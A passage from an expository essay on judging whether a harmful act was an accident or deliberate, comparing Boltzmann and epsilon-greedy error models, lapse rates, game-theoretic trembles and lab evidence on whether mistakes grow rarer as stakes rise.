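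The cap depends entirely on ε, the lapse rate. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people comparing video clips answer at random 10% of the time. At that rate, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 19, and the probability of hostility would stay below about 16%. The probability could reach 91% with a lapse rate of 0.2%, and 99% with a rate of 0.02%.

Researchers sometimes drop the lapse rate when they lack evidence for it. *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology*, a study of how people learn when the odds of reward and punishment keep changing, compared a model with and without a lapse rate. The version with lapses scored slightly worse, by 31 points with a standard error of 43, and the study kept the simpler one. This is sensible for describing ordinary decisions, where β can account for most of the noise. But a difference smaller than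 its own standard error is no evidence that lapses never happen, and using the simpler model to judge a severe harm would remove the cap that the lapse rate sets.

The cap may also change with the stakes. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) trained rats to report whether a stream of clicks or flashes was faster or slower than a set rate, with a drop of water for each right answer. The rats sometimes lapsed, answering wrongly even on the easiest streams. Across 17 rats and nearly 350,000 trials, the lapse rate averaged 21% with clicks alone, 17% with flashes alone and 6% with both. If the lapses came from clumsy movements, they should have been equally common in all three conditions. When the experimenters changed the reward for one of the two responses, only the lapses associated with that response changed. Pisupati and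 colleagues conclude that the rats were trying out options whose value they were unsure of.

Rats working for water are very different from a partner who can delete files, but the finding undermines the assumption that the error remaining in easy choices must be constant. Suppose the partner's lapse rate were 2% in everyday matters and 0.2% when H is 10. The probability of hostility would then be about 91% instead of 50%. The cap depends on the lapse rate when an archive is at stake, which the photographer may not be able to infer from everyday lapses.

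### An indifferent partner

Now suppose the photographer considers a third type of partner besides benign and hostile: an indifferent one, who could use the disk space and gains 1 from the deletion. The prior probabilities are 90% for benign, 9% for indifferent and 1% for hostile. The payoffs for the benign and hostile types are unchanged. An accident here means the partner was benign, because deleting the archive is the best action for the indifferent and hostile types.

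| Model | Benign | Indifferent | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, any H | 8.3% | 82.5% | 9.2% |
| Boltzmann, H = 1 | 76.8% | 20.9% | 2.3% |
| Boltzmann, H = 5 | 7.4% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Boltzmann, H = 10 | 0.05% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Boltzmann with lapse rate, H = 10 | 10.7% | 77.5% | 11.7% |

At an H of 10, Boltzmann choice gives an accident a probability of only about 1 in 1,900, but hostility is still unlikely. Under this model, a photographer who ruled out a mistake and concluded that the partner meant harm would be wrong about 87% of the time.

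More harm would not strengthen the case for hostility either. The indifferent partner deletes the archive 73% of the time whatever it is worth to the photographer, because only the disk space matters to it. The hostile partner deletes it almost every time once H is 5 or more. The deletion therefore favours "hostile" over "indifferent" by a ratio of only about 1.4, which is too small to overcome prior odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "indifferent". As H grows without limit, the probability of hostility approaches 13.2%.

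Real partners don't fall neatly into three types, and severity is still evidence against the partner being one that cares slightly about the photographer. A partner with λ = 0.1 that could use the space deletes the archive half the time at H = 10, where its gain and loss cancel out, but only 1.8% of the time at H = 50.

If the indifferent partner instead has no use for the space and loses 1 in wasted time by deleting the archive, then under Boltzmann choice it does so by mistake 27% of the time. At an H of 10, the Boltzmann probabilities become 0.1% benign, 71% indifferent and 29% hostile. The most likely explanation is now a mistake by a partner who had no reason to guard against it, so the photographer would be right to call it an accident, but that would be no reason for comfort. Under epsilon-greedy choice, the same change makes the indifferent partner err no more often than the benign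 one, and the probability of an accident by a benign partner rises from 8% to 45%.

### When the act costs the actor something

What a partner paid to cause a harm often shows whether the partner is hostile or indifferent when the size of the harm doesn't. Suppose H is 5 and the server charges a fee, worth 4 to the partner, for lifting the protection on old files. The benign partner now loses 9 by deleting the archive, and the hostile partner gains only 1.

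With just these two types and Boltzmann choice, the fee raises the probability that a partner who deletes the archive is hostile from 60% to 98%. The fee discourages both types from deleting it, but it discourages the benign partner far more. The hostile partner's chance of deleting the archive falls from 99% to 73%, while the benign partner's chance of deleting it by mistake falls from about 1 in 150 to 1 in 8,100. This raises the likelihood ratio from 148 to about 5,900.

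When all three types are included, the fee is also evidence against indifference. An indifferent partner who pays 4 for a space worth 1 to them ends up 3 worse off, and makes that mistake less than 5% of the time. The fee therefore lowers the probability of indifference from 80% to 37% and raises the probability of hostility from 12% to 62%, although the harm to the photographer is the same with or without it.

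Ullman and colleagues include costs of this kind in their model of helping and hindering. Each step lowers the large figure's reward by 1, and staying put lowers it by 0.1. A figure that gives no weight to the other's reward therefore has no reason to cross the maze just to block the other, and each step it takes to do so is evidence that it wants to hinder.

The fee affects epsilon-greedy choice only when it changes which action is best. If the photographer considers only benign and hostile partners, a fee of 4 leaves the probability of hostility at 50%, because the hostile partner still gains from deleting the archive. At a fee of 6, even a hostile partner would lose by deleting it. Both types then delete it only by mistake, 1% of the time each, so the deletion is no evidence of hostility and the probability drops back to 1%. Under Boltzmann choice, the probability instead rises to 99.4%,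 because the hostile partner loses only 1 by deleting the archive, while the benign partner loses 11.

Here the Boltzmann verdict seems closer to common sense. People sometimes take revenge even when they lose more by it than they gain, and an observer who treated every unprofitable attack as a random slip would be easy to exploit. This is a reason to believe that hostile agents' mistakes at least roughly follow their values, but it does not show that a benign agent's chance of a mistake keeps falling exponentially as the stakes grow.

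### Rare acts and severe acts

Epsilon-greedy choice can also give a high probability of hostility, but only because the act is unlikely as a random error. Suppose one of the partner's 100 commands deletes the archive. A benign partner who errs at random chooses that command with probability 0.02/100, or 1 in 5,000, while a hostile partner chooses it 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4,901 and the probability of hostility is 98%, up from 50% with two commands. Severity doesn't affect this result, which would be the same if the command deleted a single blurred photograph, provided that a hostile partner still wanted to delete it.

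A rare event is evidence against chance only if some other process would make it more probable. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, give the example of birthdays. Four strangers all born on 4 October seem a remarkable coincidence, and four born on 14 May, 8 July, 21 August and 25 December do not, though chance is equally likely to produce either set. The matching dates are striking because a process that brings together people who share a birthday would make them much more probable. They therefore measure the evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between that process and chance.

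The same test applies to the partner's commands. Suppose the partner ran a harmless command that neither type would have chosen. A benign partner would do that by mistake once in 5,000 times, exactly as often as it would delete the archive. A hostile partner would run the harmless command just as often, so the photographer's probability that the partner is hostile stays at 1%. The deletion is incriminating because a hostile partner would do it much more often than a benign one.

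In the Boltzmann model, rarity and severity both matter. If the other 99 commands are equally harmless, the probability of hostility is 7% when H is 1, 98.9% when H is 5 and 99.995% when H is 10. With only two commands, the probabilities are 2.7%, 60% and 99.6%. The extra commands make little difference when H is 1 because a hostile partner is nearly as likely as a benign one to pick one of the many harmless commands.

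All of this depends on how the photographer counts the options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested how near-duplicate options affect people's choices. Participants chose a path around an obstacle in the middle of a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group had two more paths on the right, equally good and similar to the first. The Boltzmann formula predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, because it counted the three right-hand paths separately, but 41% did. The paper's own model, which makes similar options share their weight, predicted 47.5%, and the difference from the observed 41% was not statistically significant.

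If the 99 harmless commands are really variants of one option, leaving the archive alone, then a photographer who follows Bobu and colleagues should count them as one. The rarity of the harmful command is then no longer evidence, and the Boltzmann ratio returns to exp(H). Grouping the commands this way makes sense if the partner was choosing between outcomes, but less sense if their finger landed on the wrong line of a menu, because the 99 harmless lines take up 99 places however similar their effects are.

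Slips are more likely to land on nearby lines, though. Suppose that 2% of the time the partner hits one of the two lines next to the one it wanted, with equal chance. If it wanted the command just above "delete archive", it would delete the archive by mistake 1% of the time, and the probability of hostility is back to about 50%. If it wanted a command at the other end of the menu, an accident is impossible under this model, and the photographer must conclude that the partner is hostile. If the photographer has no idea which harmless command the partner wanted, only two of the 99 possibilities are next to the dangerous one, and the probability of hostility is again 98%. With this kind of error, finding out what the partner was working on can matter more than the size of the loss.

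### How much the parameters decide

The 99.6% at an H of 10 depends on β being 1. With two options and no indifferent type, the verdict depends on β multiplied by H, so a β of 0.5 at an H of 10 gives the same 60% as a β of 1 at an H of 5. A β of 0.1 at an H of 10 gives 2.7%. All three values of β describe partners who prefer better outcomes and make severe mistakes less often than minor ones, yet the photographer would forgive the partner if β were 0.1 and be almost certain the partner was hostile if β were 1.

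Epsilon-greedy verdicts also depend on their parameter, but less strongly. The probability of hostility is 8% when ε is 0.2 and 91% when ε is 0.002. When ε is small, dividing it by ten multiplies the likelihood ratio by about ten, whereas raising β from 0.1 to 1 when H is 10 multiplies the ratio by about 8,000, because β is in the exponent. An error in β also matters more as the harm gets worse. If the true β is 10% below the photographer's estimate of 1, the ratio is too high by a factor of 1.6 when H is 5 and by a factor of 7.4 when H is 20.

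*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier work often didn't measure β, but either left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb. The paper also proves that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability the model gives to that choice under the person's true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a benign partner who has deleted the archive, that probability is at most exp(−βH). An observer who assumes too high a β may therefore be surest of hostility when a benign agent has made a bad mistake.

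Borrowing a β from another study is no safer. Ullman and colleagues set β to 2, which would lower the crossing point in the photographer's example to an H of 2.3. But their unit of value was one step in a maze, and nobody knows how many steps an archive is worth, so their β can't be applied to this example.

An observer can instead treat β as unknown. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) models people who watch someone choose and infer how self-interested, altruistic, envious or guilt-prone that person is. The model's observer starts with a range of beliefs about the person's motives and about how random their choices are, and updates both as it sees more choices.

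Even a little uncertainty about β changes the verdict on a severe harm. Suppose the photographer thinks there is a 90% chance that β is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 0.5. At an H of 10, the probability that the deletion was an accident rises from 0.4% to 6.6%. If it was an accident, there is about a 94% chance that the partner belongs to the more careless group, with a β of 0.5. So a photographer who forgives the partner also has reason to think the partner is careless, and may still not want to keep sharing the server with it.

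The photographer might be wrong about the whole model, too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that any very small calculated probability depends on the argument behind it being sound. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They grant that doubt about an argument could just as well lower a moderate estimate, but when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher.

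The Boltzmann chance of a benign deletion at an H of 10, 1 in 22,000, is the sort of number they have in mind. Suppose the photographer is 95% confident in Boltzmann choice with a β of 1 and gives the other 5% to epsilon-greedy choice with an ε of 0.02. The probability of an accident is then about 5%, more than ten times what it would be under the Boltzmann model alone. At an H of 20, it would be one in five million under the Boltzmann model alone, but for this photographer it is still 4.7%, and more harm will not reduce it. The arithmetic is the same as if the photographer were certain of Boltzmann choice with a lapse rate of 0.1%. So even an observer who thinks that agents probably never lapse should limit how much severity counts as evidence against them, unless that observer is also sure of the error model.

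## Was it a slip in carrying out the choice, or an error in making it?

Someone who writes last year's date on a cheque in early January, despite knowing what year it is, has made an execution slip. Amaya uses this example of a slip in *Out of Habit*. Someone who misreads an invitation and arrives for dinner a day early did exactly what they chose to do, so their mistake is a decision error.

*Responsibility for mistakes* (2013) starts from a pair of cases by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Two neighbours keep their donkeys in the same field, and one decides to shoot his own. In the first case, he aims, fires, and finds that he has killed his neighbour's donkey. In the second, he aims at the right donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he hits his neighbour's. Austin thought the first was a mistake and the second was an accident. Hansen and Chemla (2015) tested his methods experimentally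 in *Linguistic experiments and ordinary language philosophy*, and their results were mixed overall but supported this distinction. The first shooting is a decision error, because it came from a false belief about which donkey was which. The second is closer to an execution slip, though the man made no error in aiming or firing. The photographer would call both accidents, because neither man meant his neighbour any harm.

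### Both kinds of error can depend on the stakes

Slips and decision errors can each be stakes-sensitive or stakes-insensitive, and all four combinations occur. Some examples suggest a simpler rule, that slips are stakes-insensitive and decision errors stakes-sensitive. A finger lands on the wrong key whatever the key does, while a person comparing two options is less likely to pick the worse one when it is much worse.

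| | Chance of error does not depend on the stakes | Chance of error falls as the stakes rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Execution slip** | The partner clears dozens of folders a day and sometimes clicks one line too low, without looking at what is there. | The partner reads a command back before running it when valuable files are nearby, and so catches more of its typing errors. |
| **Decision error** | The partner wrongly believes that the photographer keeps copies of everything, and deletes large and small archives alike. | The partner judges folders at a glance. It may undervalue a few good pictures, but it would hardly take ten years of work for rubbish. |

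Slips in carrying out a choice are common among skilled people. According to Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, they happen during familiar tasks that people can do without concentrating. If the partner concentrates when more is at stake, its slips become rarer, as in van Damme and Weibull's model, where care takes effort.

A partner that is sure of the copies takes no extra care, however conscientious it is, because it sees almost nothing at stake. If it had some doubt, it might check before deleting a large archive but not a small one, and its errors would then become rarer as the stakes rose. So learning that the deletion was a slip, or that it came from a false belief, doesn't tell the photographer whether the size of the loss is evidence against an accident. The photographer also needs to know whether the partner could see what was at stake and would have taken more care if it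 had.

### A wrong move or a wrong plan

Game theorists draw a similar distinction between two kinds of mistake, which they call trembles. In the extensive form of a game, which sets out the players' moves in order as a tree, a tremble is a single wrong move, after which the player carries on sensibly. In the normal form, where each player starts by choosing a complete plan for every situation that might arise, a tremble is a wrong plan, which the player then follows to the end. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Equilibrium Refinements* that an observer should still expect rational play after a wrong move, but that "all bets are off" after a wrong plan.

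Suppose the photographer catches the deletion while the archive can still be recovered. The partner is benign, and every outcome is worth the same to both of them. An untouched archive would have been worth 10. The photographer can lock the partner out and recover part of the archive alone, which is worth 6, or let the partner, who knows the system better, attempt a full recovery. The partner will then either restore the archive, which is worth 9, or permanently overwrite it, which is worth 0.

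If r is the chance that the partner restores the archive, letting it try is worth 9r, so the photographer should lock it out only if r is below two-thirds. If trembles affect single moves and happen 1% of the time, r is 99% and the photographer should let the partner try. If trembles affect whole plans, the deletion may be the first step of a plan that ends in recovery or of one that ends in overwriting. If those two plans are equally likely, r is 50% and the photographer should lock the partner out. The deletion can be equally improbable in both cases, but one error makes the next more likely only when trembles affect whole plans.

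Selten preferred trembles at single moves. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he argued that the normal form was inadequate for his purpose and introduced the agent normal form, which assigns each of a player's decision points to a separate agent with the same payoffs. A tremble by one agent doesn't make the others more likely to err. As Wolitzky notes, an equilibrium that survives trembles of this kind is always subgame perfect, meaning that the players' strategies remain an equilibrium in every part of the tree that forms a game of its own. An equilibrium that survives trembles over whole plans may not be subgame perfect, because errors at different points can be correlated. For example, the plan "leave the archive alone, and lock the partner out if it is deleted" survives equal trembles over plans, but once the archive is gone, locking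 out a partner who would almost certainly restore it is a poor response.

The two answers agree again if worse plans are much rarer. A benign partner does worse by deleting and overwriting the archive than by deleting and restoring it. Under Myerson's condition, with an ε of 0.01, the first plan is at most a hundredth as likely as the second, so r is at least 99% and the photographer should again let the partner try. Wolitzky sees this as the real point of Myerson's ranking, which makes a second error much less likely because that error adds to the loss from the first, and does so without treating each decision point as a separate agent.

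A player may also have to consider its own chance of slipping. In a game from *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019), one player can make a simple choice herself or pass it to another player. The right choice gives both of them 1, and the wrong one gives both 0. If trembles can occur at any single move, she may pass the choice on because she thinks the other player is less likely to slip. Under a rival concept, quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player allows for other people's slips but not for her own later ones, so she keeps the choice. But this concept also lets her turn down a certain 1 for a further choice between 1 and 0, where she could slip. Blume and Meier find this odd, and propose that players should treat their own future slips as possible but far less likely than everyone else's. They also construct a game in which no equilibrium satisfies both older concepts.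 These conflicts depend on exact ties, and with almost any other payoffs the two concepts select the same strategies. Still, people do sometimes hand a choice to someone they think is less likely to slip, as when a partner asks the photographer to press the key.

Errors of reasoning can overturn predictions that slips leave unchanged. In the centipede game, two players take turns either to end the game, taking the larger share of a pot, or to pass and let the pot grow. Reasoning back from the last turn implies that the first player should end the game at once, and vanishingly rare slips at single moves don't change that. *Backward induction with players who doubt others' faultlessness* instead assumes that each player sees a small chance that others will analyse the same position and reach a different conclusion. Under that assumption, the prediction that players won't cooperate by passing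 fails if the game is long enough.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary and colleagues, whose maze agent wasted a key on the wrong door, model an agent that can go wrong in three ways. It can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone spelling a word has the letters in the wrong order. It can plan short-sightedly, because it thinks only a limited number of steps ahead and carries out those steps before planning again. It can also fail to carry out its plan, with a fixed probability of taking another available action, each equally likely. These slips are therefore stakes-insensitive, much like those in epsilon-greedy choice, except that they depart from the agent's plan, which may itself be bad.

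The planning stage has noise of its own. The agent looks for a route by exploring possible positions, and picks the next position s to explore with probability proportional to

exp(−f(s)/γ),

where f(s) is its estimate of the total cost of reaching the goal through s, and a larger γ makes the search more random. This is the Boltzmann formula, applied to what the agent thinks about instead of what it does. The estimate can also be wrong. In the maze it ignores locked doors, so an agent that doesn't search far enough can overlook its need for a key.

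The baseline was an ordinary Boltzmann agent, which calculates the true future value of every position, with a penalty of 1 for each action, and then chooses its actions noisily. Alanqary and colleagues also tested versions of their own model with one kind of mistake removed. The version without short-sighted planning combines good plans with uniform slips, so it differs from the baseline mainly in that its worse slips are no rarer than its milder ones.

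For the first experiment, they recruited 20 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 18. Each person watched 16 animations of an agent trying to reach one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Some agents took the best route. Others took a few false steps and corrected themselves, had to turn back for a key, or used up their keys and could never reach the gem they wanted. The animations paused at intervals so viewers could pick the gem or gems the agent was most likely trying to reach, and viewers earned more for favouring the right one. The full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the average human judgement across all 16 animations.

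The models differed most clearly on the agent that locked its own gem out of reach. The full model, like the human viewers, still inferred that the red gem was the agent's goal, while the Boltzmann observer shifted towards the yellow one.

On animations where the only errors were false steps, the two models with action noise alone did slightly better than the full model, as expected, since those animations contained no bad plans for the full model to explain. The result does little to favour either kind of noise, because a false step that the agent soon corrects sets the agent back only slightly. Both models did far worse on the mistaken plans, and the version of the full model without slips did far worse on the false steps.

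In the second experiment, agents stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Each person saw ten of 16 animations, and the analysis covered 27 of the 32 people recruited. One agent meant to spell "pear" and stacked "paer". Viewers recognised the intended word once all four letters were in place, but the Boltzmann observer rated words such as "reap" as more likely because they took fewer moves to reach from there. The full model's correlation with human judgements was 0.86. It did best on the misspellings, but other models slightly outperformed it on mistaken plans and actions. The Boltzmann model did well even on the short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents needed to undo only one or two actions, which looks much like a slip. In a workshop version of the paper, they report slightly higher correlations, 0.88 and 0.89, because they fitted the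 models separately to each animation.

Leaving one kind of mistake out of a model can distort its fitted parameters. In the block experiment, the full model fitted best with a slip rate of 5%, but without short-sighted planning the best rate was 20%. The Boltzmann model's precision parameter also changed sixteenfold between the experiments, from 0.125 in the maze to 2 with the blocks, although each action carried a penalty of 1 in both.

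People could often infer the right goal without being able to say what had gone wrong. When asked about the last two animations they had seen, they never reported a mistake where there was none, and they noticed 81% of real ones in the maze and 70% with the blocks. But they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. The photographer's impression that the partner "just slipped" may therefore be less reliable than the impression of the partner's goal. The experiments were also small, and no agent in them harmed anyone, so they show how people infer goals despite mistakes but don't test how well people tell a blunder from malice.

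### Harm done in good faith

An observer who applies Boltzmann noise to correctly computed values assumes that the agent knows the consequences of each action and sometimes chooses a worse one anyway. Such an observer can almost never explain a severe harm as one the agent caused in good faith, without foreseeing it. The observer will instead look for an explanation in which the agent considered the harm worth causing, or at least not worth avoiding.

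Suppose the freed disk space is worth 1 to either type of partner, the archive is worth 10 to the photographer, and the photographer again starts with a 1% suspicion of hostility. With a β of 1 and correct beliefs, a benign partner deletes the archive about once in 8,100 occasions, and a partner who deletes it is 98.8% likely to be hostile. Now suppose that either type has a 1% chance of wrongly believing that a second copy exists. A benign partner with that belief sees only the gain of 1 and deletes the archive 73% of the time. The overall chance that a benign partner deletes the archive rises to about 1 in 135, and the probability of hostility after a deletion falls to 58%. If the archive is worth 20 instead of 10, that probability is still 58%, because the false belief is just as likely. Here ignorance has the same effect as a lapse rate, even though the partner carries out its choice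 correctly.

Signs of purpose can mislead an observer who considers only slips. Suppose the partner selected the archive, confirmed the deletion and then emptied the recycle bin. If it slips independently on 1% of steps, it would do all three by mistake one time in a million. But a benign partner who wrongly believes there is a second copy would carry out all three steps competently because of that single error. The photographer should therefore expect this sequence from such a partner, even though it is very unlikely to be a run of slips.

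Short-sighted plans cause the same trouble. A partner might delete a large catalogue file to free up space because it didn't think far enough ahead to realise that the photographs can't be opened without it. Every step serves a harmless goal, and the loss appears only at the end. An observer who assumes that the partner foresaw the loss will conclude that the partner accepted or wanted it.

An observer can avoid this problem and keep Boltzmann noise by computing the values from what the partner believed, and Alanqary and colleagues cite earlier models that infer mistaken beliefs from behaviour. But almost any harmful act would be innocent under some belief, so an observer who assumes such beliefs too readily can excuse almost anything. In the example, if only one partner in 10,000 would wrongly believe that a second copy exists, the probability of hostility returns to 98%. The photographer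 therefore needs evidence about what the partner believed, such as an old message that mentions a backup or a folder name that suggests duplicates.

### Blame and recurrence

*Responsibility for mistakes* says that people who cause unintended harm usually admit causing it but deny full moral responsibility: "Yes, I broke your vase, but I didn't mean to." A partner can make this plea after either kind of error, but the photographer can challenge it on different grounds in each case. If the partner acted on a false belief, the photographer can ask why it believed that and whether it should have checked, given what it might destroy. After a slip there may be no belief to criticise, but the photographer can still ask whether the partner should have paid more attention, or arranged the work so that one wrong key could not destroy an archive.

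The answers may also show how much weight the partner gives to the photographer's losses. If it double-checks commands that affect its own files but not those that affect the photographer's, its slips are still accidents, but they are also evidence of a low λ. A slip that no reasonable amount of attention would have prevented is not such evidence.

The chance of a repeat also depends on the kind of error. HSE advises employers that training can't eliminate slips, because trained people make them in familiar tasks, but that better design can make them rarer and less damaging. A partner who slipped and apologised is therefore about as likely to slip again next month, unless the server starts asking for confirmation. Keeping deleted files for a while would limit the damage. For mistakes in judgement, HSE regards training as the key. A partner who wrongly believes that everything has a copy is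 likely to delete the next archive too, unless somebody corrects the belief. Correcting one belief does less for a partner who plans too few steps ahead and who may leave the catalogue file alone but make a similar mistake with a different file.

HSE puts deliberate breaches of a rule in a separate category. Workers who take shortcuts know they are breaking the rule, but they are usually trying to get the job done and rarely mean harm. Mistakes due to poor training can also look like deliberate breaches. If the partner deleted the archive despite an instruction not to delete anything, the photographer can conclude that it disobeyed only after establishing that it knew the instruction covered the archive. Even then, it may have broken the rule believing that nothing of value would be lost.

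## Do people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more?

In most laboratory experiments, people make fewer mistakes when a mistake costs them more, but the effect is weaker and less regular than Boltzmann choice with a fixed β predicts. Some people's errors hardly seem to depend on cost, and multiplying every payoff in a game can leave behaviour almost unchanged. These experiments measure cost by how much money the person making the mistake could lose. They therefore help the photographer judge how a partner who cared about the archive might err, but not whether the partner cared.

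### Deviations in coordination games

A coordination game rewards people for making the same choice as others, as when colleagues all gain from using the same software. Over many rounds, most players settle into choosing whatever would have paid best against the others' previous choices. Economists call this the myopic best response and call any other choice a deviation. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, had people play in networks and found that 96% of their decisions were best responses. Deviations were rarer when they cost more, which counts against a purely stakes-insensitive model. The rate of deviation also varied from person to person, and with recent payoffs in a way that suggested trial and error.

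Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, ran a similar experiment with players whose interests conflicted. In Hong Kong, 240 students played 200 rounds in sessions of 20 students. Each student chose action a or b and earned more when more of the others chose the same action. Group A preferred everyone to choose a, and group B preferred everyone to choose b. In the first of three versions, if everyone chose a, group A players got 57 points each and group B players got 33. If everyone chose b, group A players got 43 and group B players got 67. After each round, the students learned how many people had chosen each action and their own earnings.

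More than 92% of choices were best responses. To explain the rest, Lim and Neary estimated how the chance of a deviation changed with the payoff of the best response and with the payoff of the deviation. Under epsilon-greedy choice, neither payoff should matter, while under Boltzmann choice, people should deviate less often when the best response pays more and more often when the deviation does. In the pooled sessions, Lim and Neary found the first effect but not the second, and no single session showed statistically significant evidence of both. The result fits neither model, although the first effect came mainly from one version of the game.

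It would be odd if people cared about only one of the two payoffs, and the design makes their effects hard to separate. When nine of the others choose a in the first version, a group A player gets 27 points from a and 23 from b. When 18 of them do, the player gets 54 from a and 2 from b. For a given group and a given best action, one payoff always falls as the other rises, in a fixed proportion. The analysis can separate their effects only by comparing different groups or different best actions, which also differ in other ways.

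How the payoffs were displayed may also have mattered. The students saw what they had just earned, which was usually the payoff of a best response, but they had to work out what the other action would have paid. In most rounds they had ten seconds to choose. Mäs and Nax described the game with a table of payoffs, according to Lim and Neary, so the cost of a deviation was easier to see. If this explains why only Mäs and Nax found a clear effect of cost, an observer should ask whether the agent could see the stakes before assuming that they affected its error rate.

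Many of the deviations were probably not errors. Students who had just deviated did so again in the next round about half the time, while students who had just played a best response deviated only 3% to 4% of the time. In exit surveys, some students said they had deviated to signal that they were unhappy with the current outcome. Someone who gives up a few points now to move the group towards a better outcome may be taking the best action by their own values. Mäs and Nax found little sign that participants deviated several times in a row, but their participants did not know one another's payoffs or the shape of the network, so they perhaps had less reason to send signals.

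Lim and Neary also found that people tended to deviate towards the outcome their own group preferred. When a was the best response, group A players deviated in 1% to 7% of their choices, depending on the version, and group B players in 18% to 35%. This difference is consistent with purposeful deviation, but a stakes-sensitive model also predicts it, because group B players had less to lose. In the first version, if everyone else was choosing a, a group B player who switched to b lost 33 points, while a group A player lost 57. Similarly, if the photographer's partner tends to make errors in its own favour, they may be deliberate, or the partner may take less care over mistakes that do it less harm.

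### Constant errors or value-based errors?

Economists who study gambles have disagreed about the same question. In 1994 Harless and Camerer assumed that a person choosing between two gambles is equally likely to pick the wrong one whatever the gambles are. In the same year Hey and Orme assumed that people misjudge the difference in value between the gambles by a random amount, so they rarely choose the wrong one when the difference is large. Harless and Camerer pooled the data from all their participants, while Hey and Orme analysed each person separately, so nobody could tell from their papers which assumption was better.

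Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, applied both assumptions to Hey and Orme's data. Eighty people had answered 100 questions about which of two gambles they preferred, and answered the same questions again several days later. Each time, they played out one of their choices for real money. Carbone and Hey had to estimate each person's preferences and errors together, since a choice is a mistake only if the person preferred the other gamble. Under the constant-error assumption, the best account of someone's preferences is the one that mispredicts the fewest of their answers, while under the value-based assumption the size of each mistake also matters.

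Which error model fitted better depended on what the researchers assumed about preferences. When they assumed that people maximise expected utility, which weights the value of each prize by its probability, the model with value-based errors fitted 46 of the 80 people better. The model with constant errors fitted 48 of them better when the researchers assumed that people distort the probabilities. An observer who is wrong about what somebody wants can therefore also be wrong about how that person makes mistakes.

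Carbone and Hey then compared the two assumptions for each person under nine theories of preference. The value-based error did consistently better for 32 people and the constant error for 21, with no significant difference for the other 27. They would have expected only about four significant results by chance. That comparison overstates the evidence, because it treats the nine fits as independent when they all use the same answers. Still, the split supports their conclusion that a single error model for everyone would be seriously misleading.

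If the photographer used these proportions, giving 40% weight to constant errors (ε = 0.02) and 60% to Boltzmann errors (β = 1), the earlier 99.6% probability of hostility at a harm of 10 would fall to 71%. The proportions come from a study of gambles and shouldn't be applied directly to deleted files, but differences between people are a good reason to give some weight to both models.

Even careful people can have a constant error rate. Carbone and Hey discuss a theory by Shugan in which people keep comparing two options until they are confident enough to choose. Somebody who always stops at 95% confidence will be wrong about 5% of the time, and will take longer over close decisions than over easy ones. Carbone and Hey object that this person would need to know the difference in value beforehand to decide how many comparisons to make, and anyone who knew that would already know which option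 was better. The objection seems weaker if people decide when to stop as they go along, based on the comparisons so far. In any case, a person might well demand more than 95% confidence before doing something irreversible, and their error rate would then fall as the stakes rose.

Choices with an obviously worse option are a further test, such as a choice between two gambles with the same odds when one has smaller prizes. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, point to earlier evidence that people choose the worse option far less often than value-based errors alone predict. Models in which people's tastes vary from moment to moment, but people always choose what they currently prefer, predict that no one will ever choose the worse option, and sometimes people do. Bhatia and Loomes conclude that researchers need to allow for both kinds of noise. A β estimated from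 difficult comparisons may therefore exaggerate how often people make mistakes when one option is obviously worse.

Varying tastes also make the distinction between an accident and a deliberate act less clear. If the partner cares less about the photographer one afternoon and deletes the archive to free disk space, it has made no error by the values it held at the time. It may sincerely regret the deletion the next day, but the photographer may still be right to worry that its values will shift again.

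### What happens when every payoff grows

Boltzmann choice with a fixed β predicts that people make far fewer mistakes when all payoffs are scaled up. With a β of 1 and two options whose payoffs differ by 1, multiplying both payoffs by four should cut the error rate from 27% to 1.8%, even though the ratio between the payoffs stays the same.

In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) tested whether larger payoffs change how people play two-player games that, like penalty kicks, reward unpredictability. The logit model predicted that they would, even though the Nash equilibrium stayed the same. The experiments found little support for that prediction. A version of the model that allowed for differences between players fitted the data significantly better.

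Logit still broadly predicted how players in this experiment departed from Nash equilibrium within a single game. Players responded to how their options compared, but not to the overall size of the payoffs.

Switching to another formula can't fully solve the problem if the new formula is in the regular quantal response family, in which an action becomes likelier when its own payoff rises. *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2019) cites a proof of this by Friedman. Suppose only the difference between payoffs matters, as in logit. Doubling payoffs of 3 and 2 gives 6 and 4, which has the same effect as raising the 3 to 4, because the difference becomes 2 either way. Raising the better option's payoff makes it likelier, so the formula must predict that people choose it more often after the doubling. Such a formula can be almost unaffected by scale only if it is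 also almost unaffected by payoff differences.

Now suppose that only the ratio of the payoffs matters. Multiplying every payoff by the same number then has no effect on people's choices, but adding the same amount to every payoff does. In the simplest ratio formula, people choose an option worth 2 over an option worth 1 two-thirds of the time. If they get a bonus of 10 for either choice, the values become 12 and 11, and they choose the better option only 52% of the time. It would be strange if a bonus they get either way made people so much worse at choosing.

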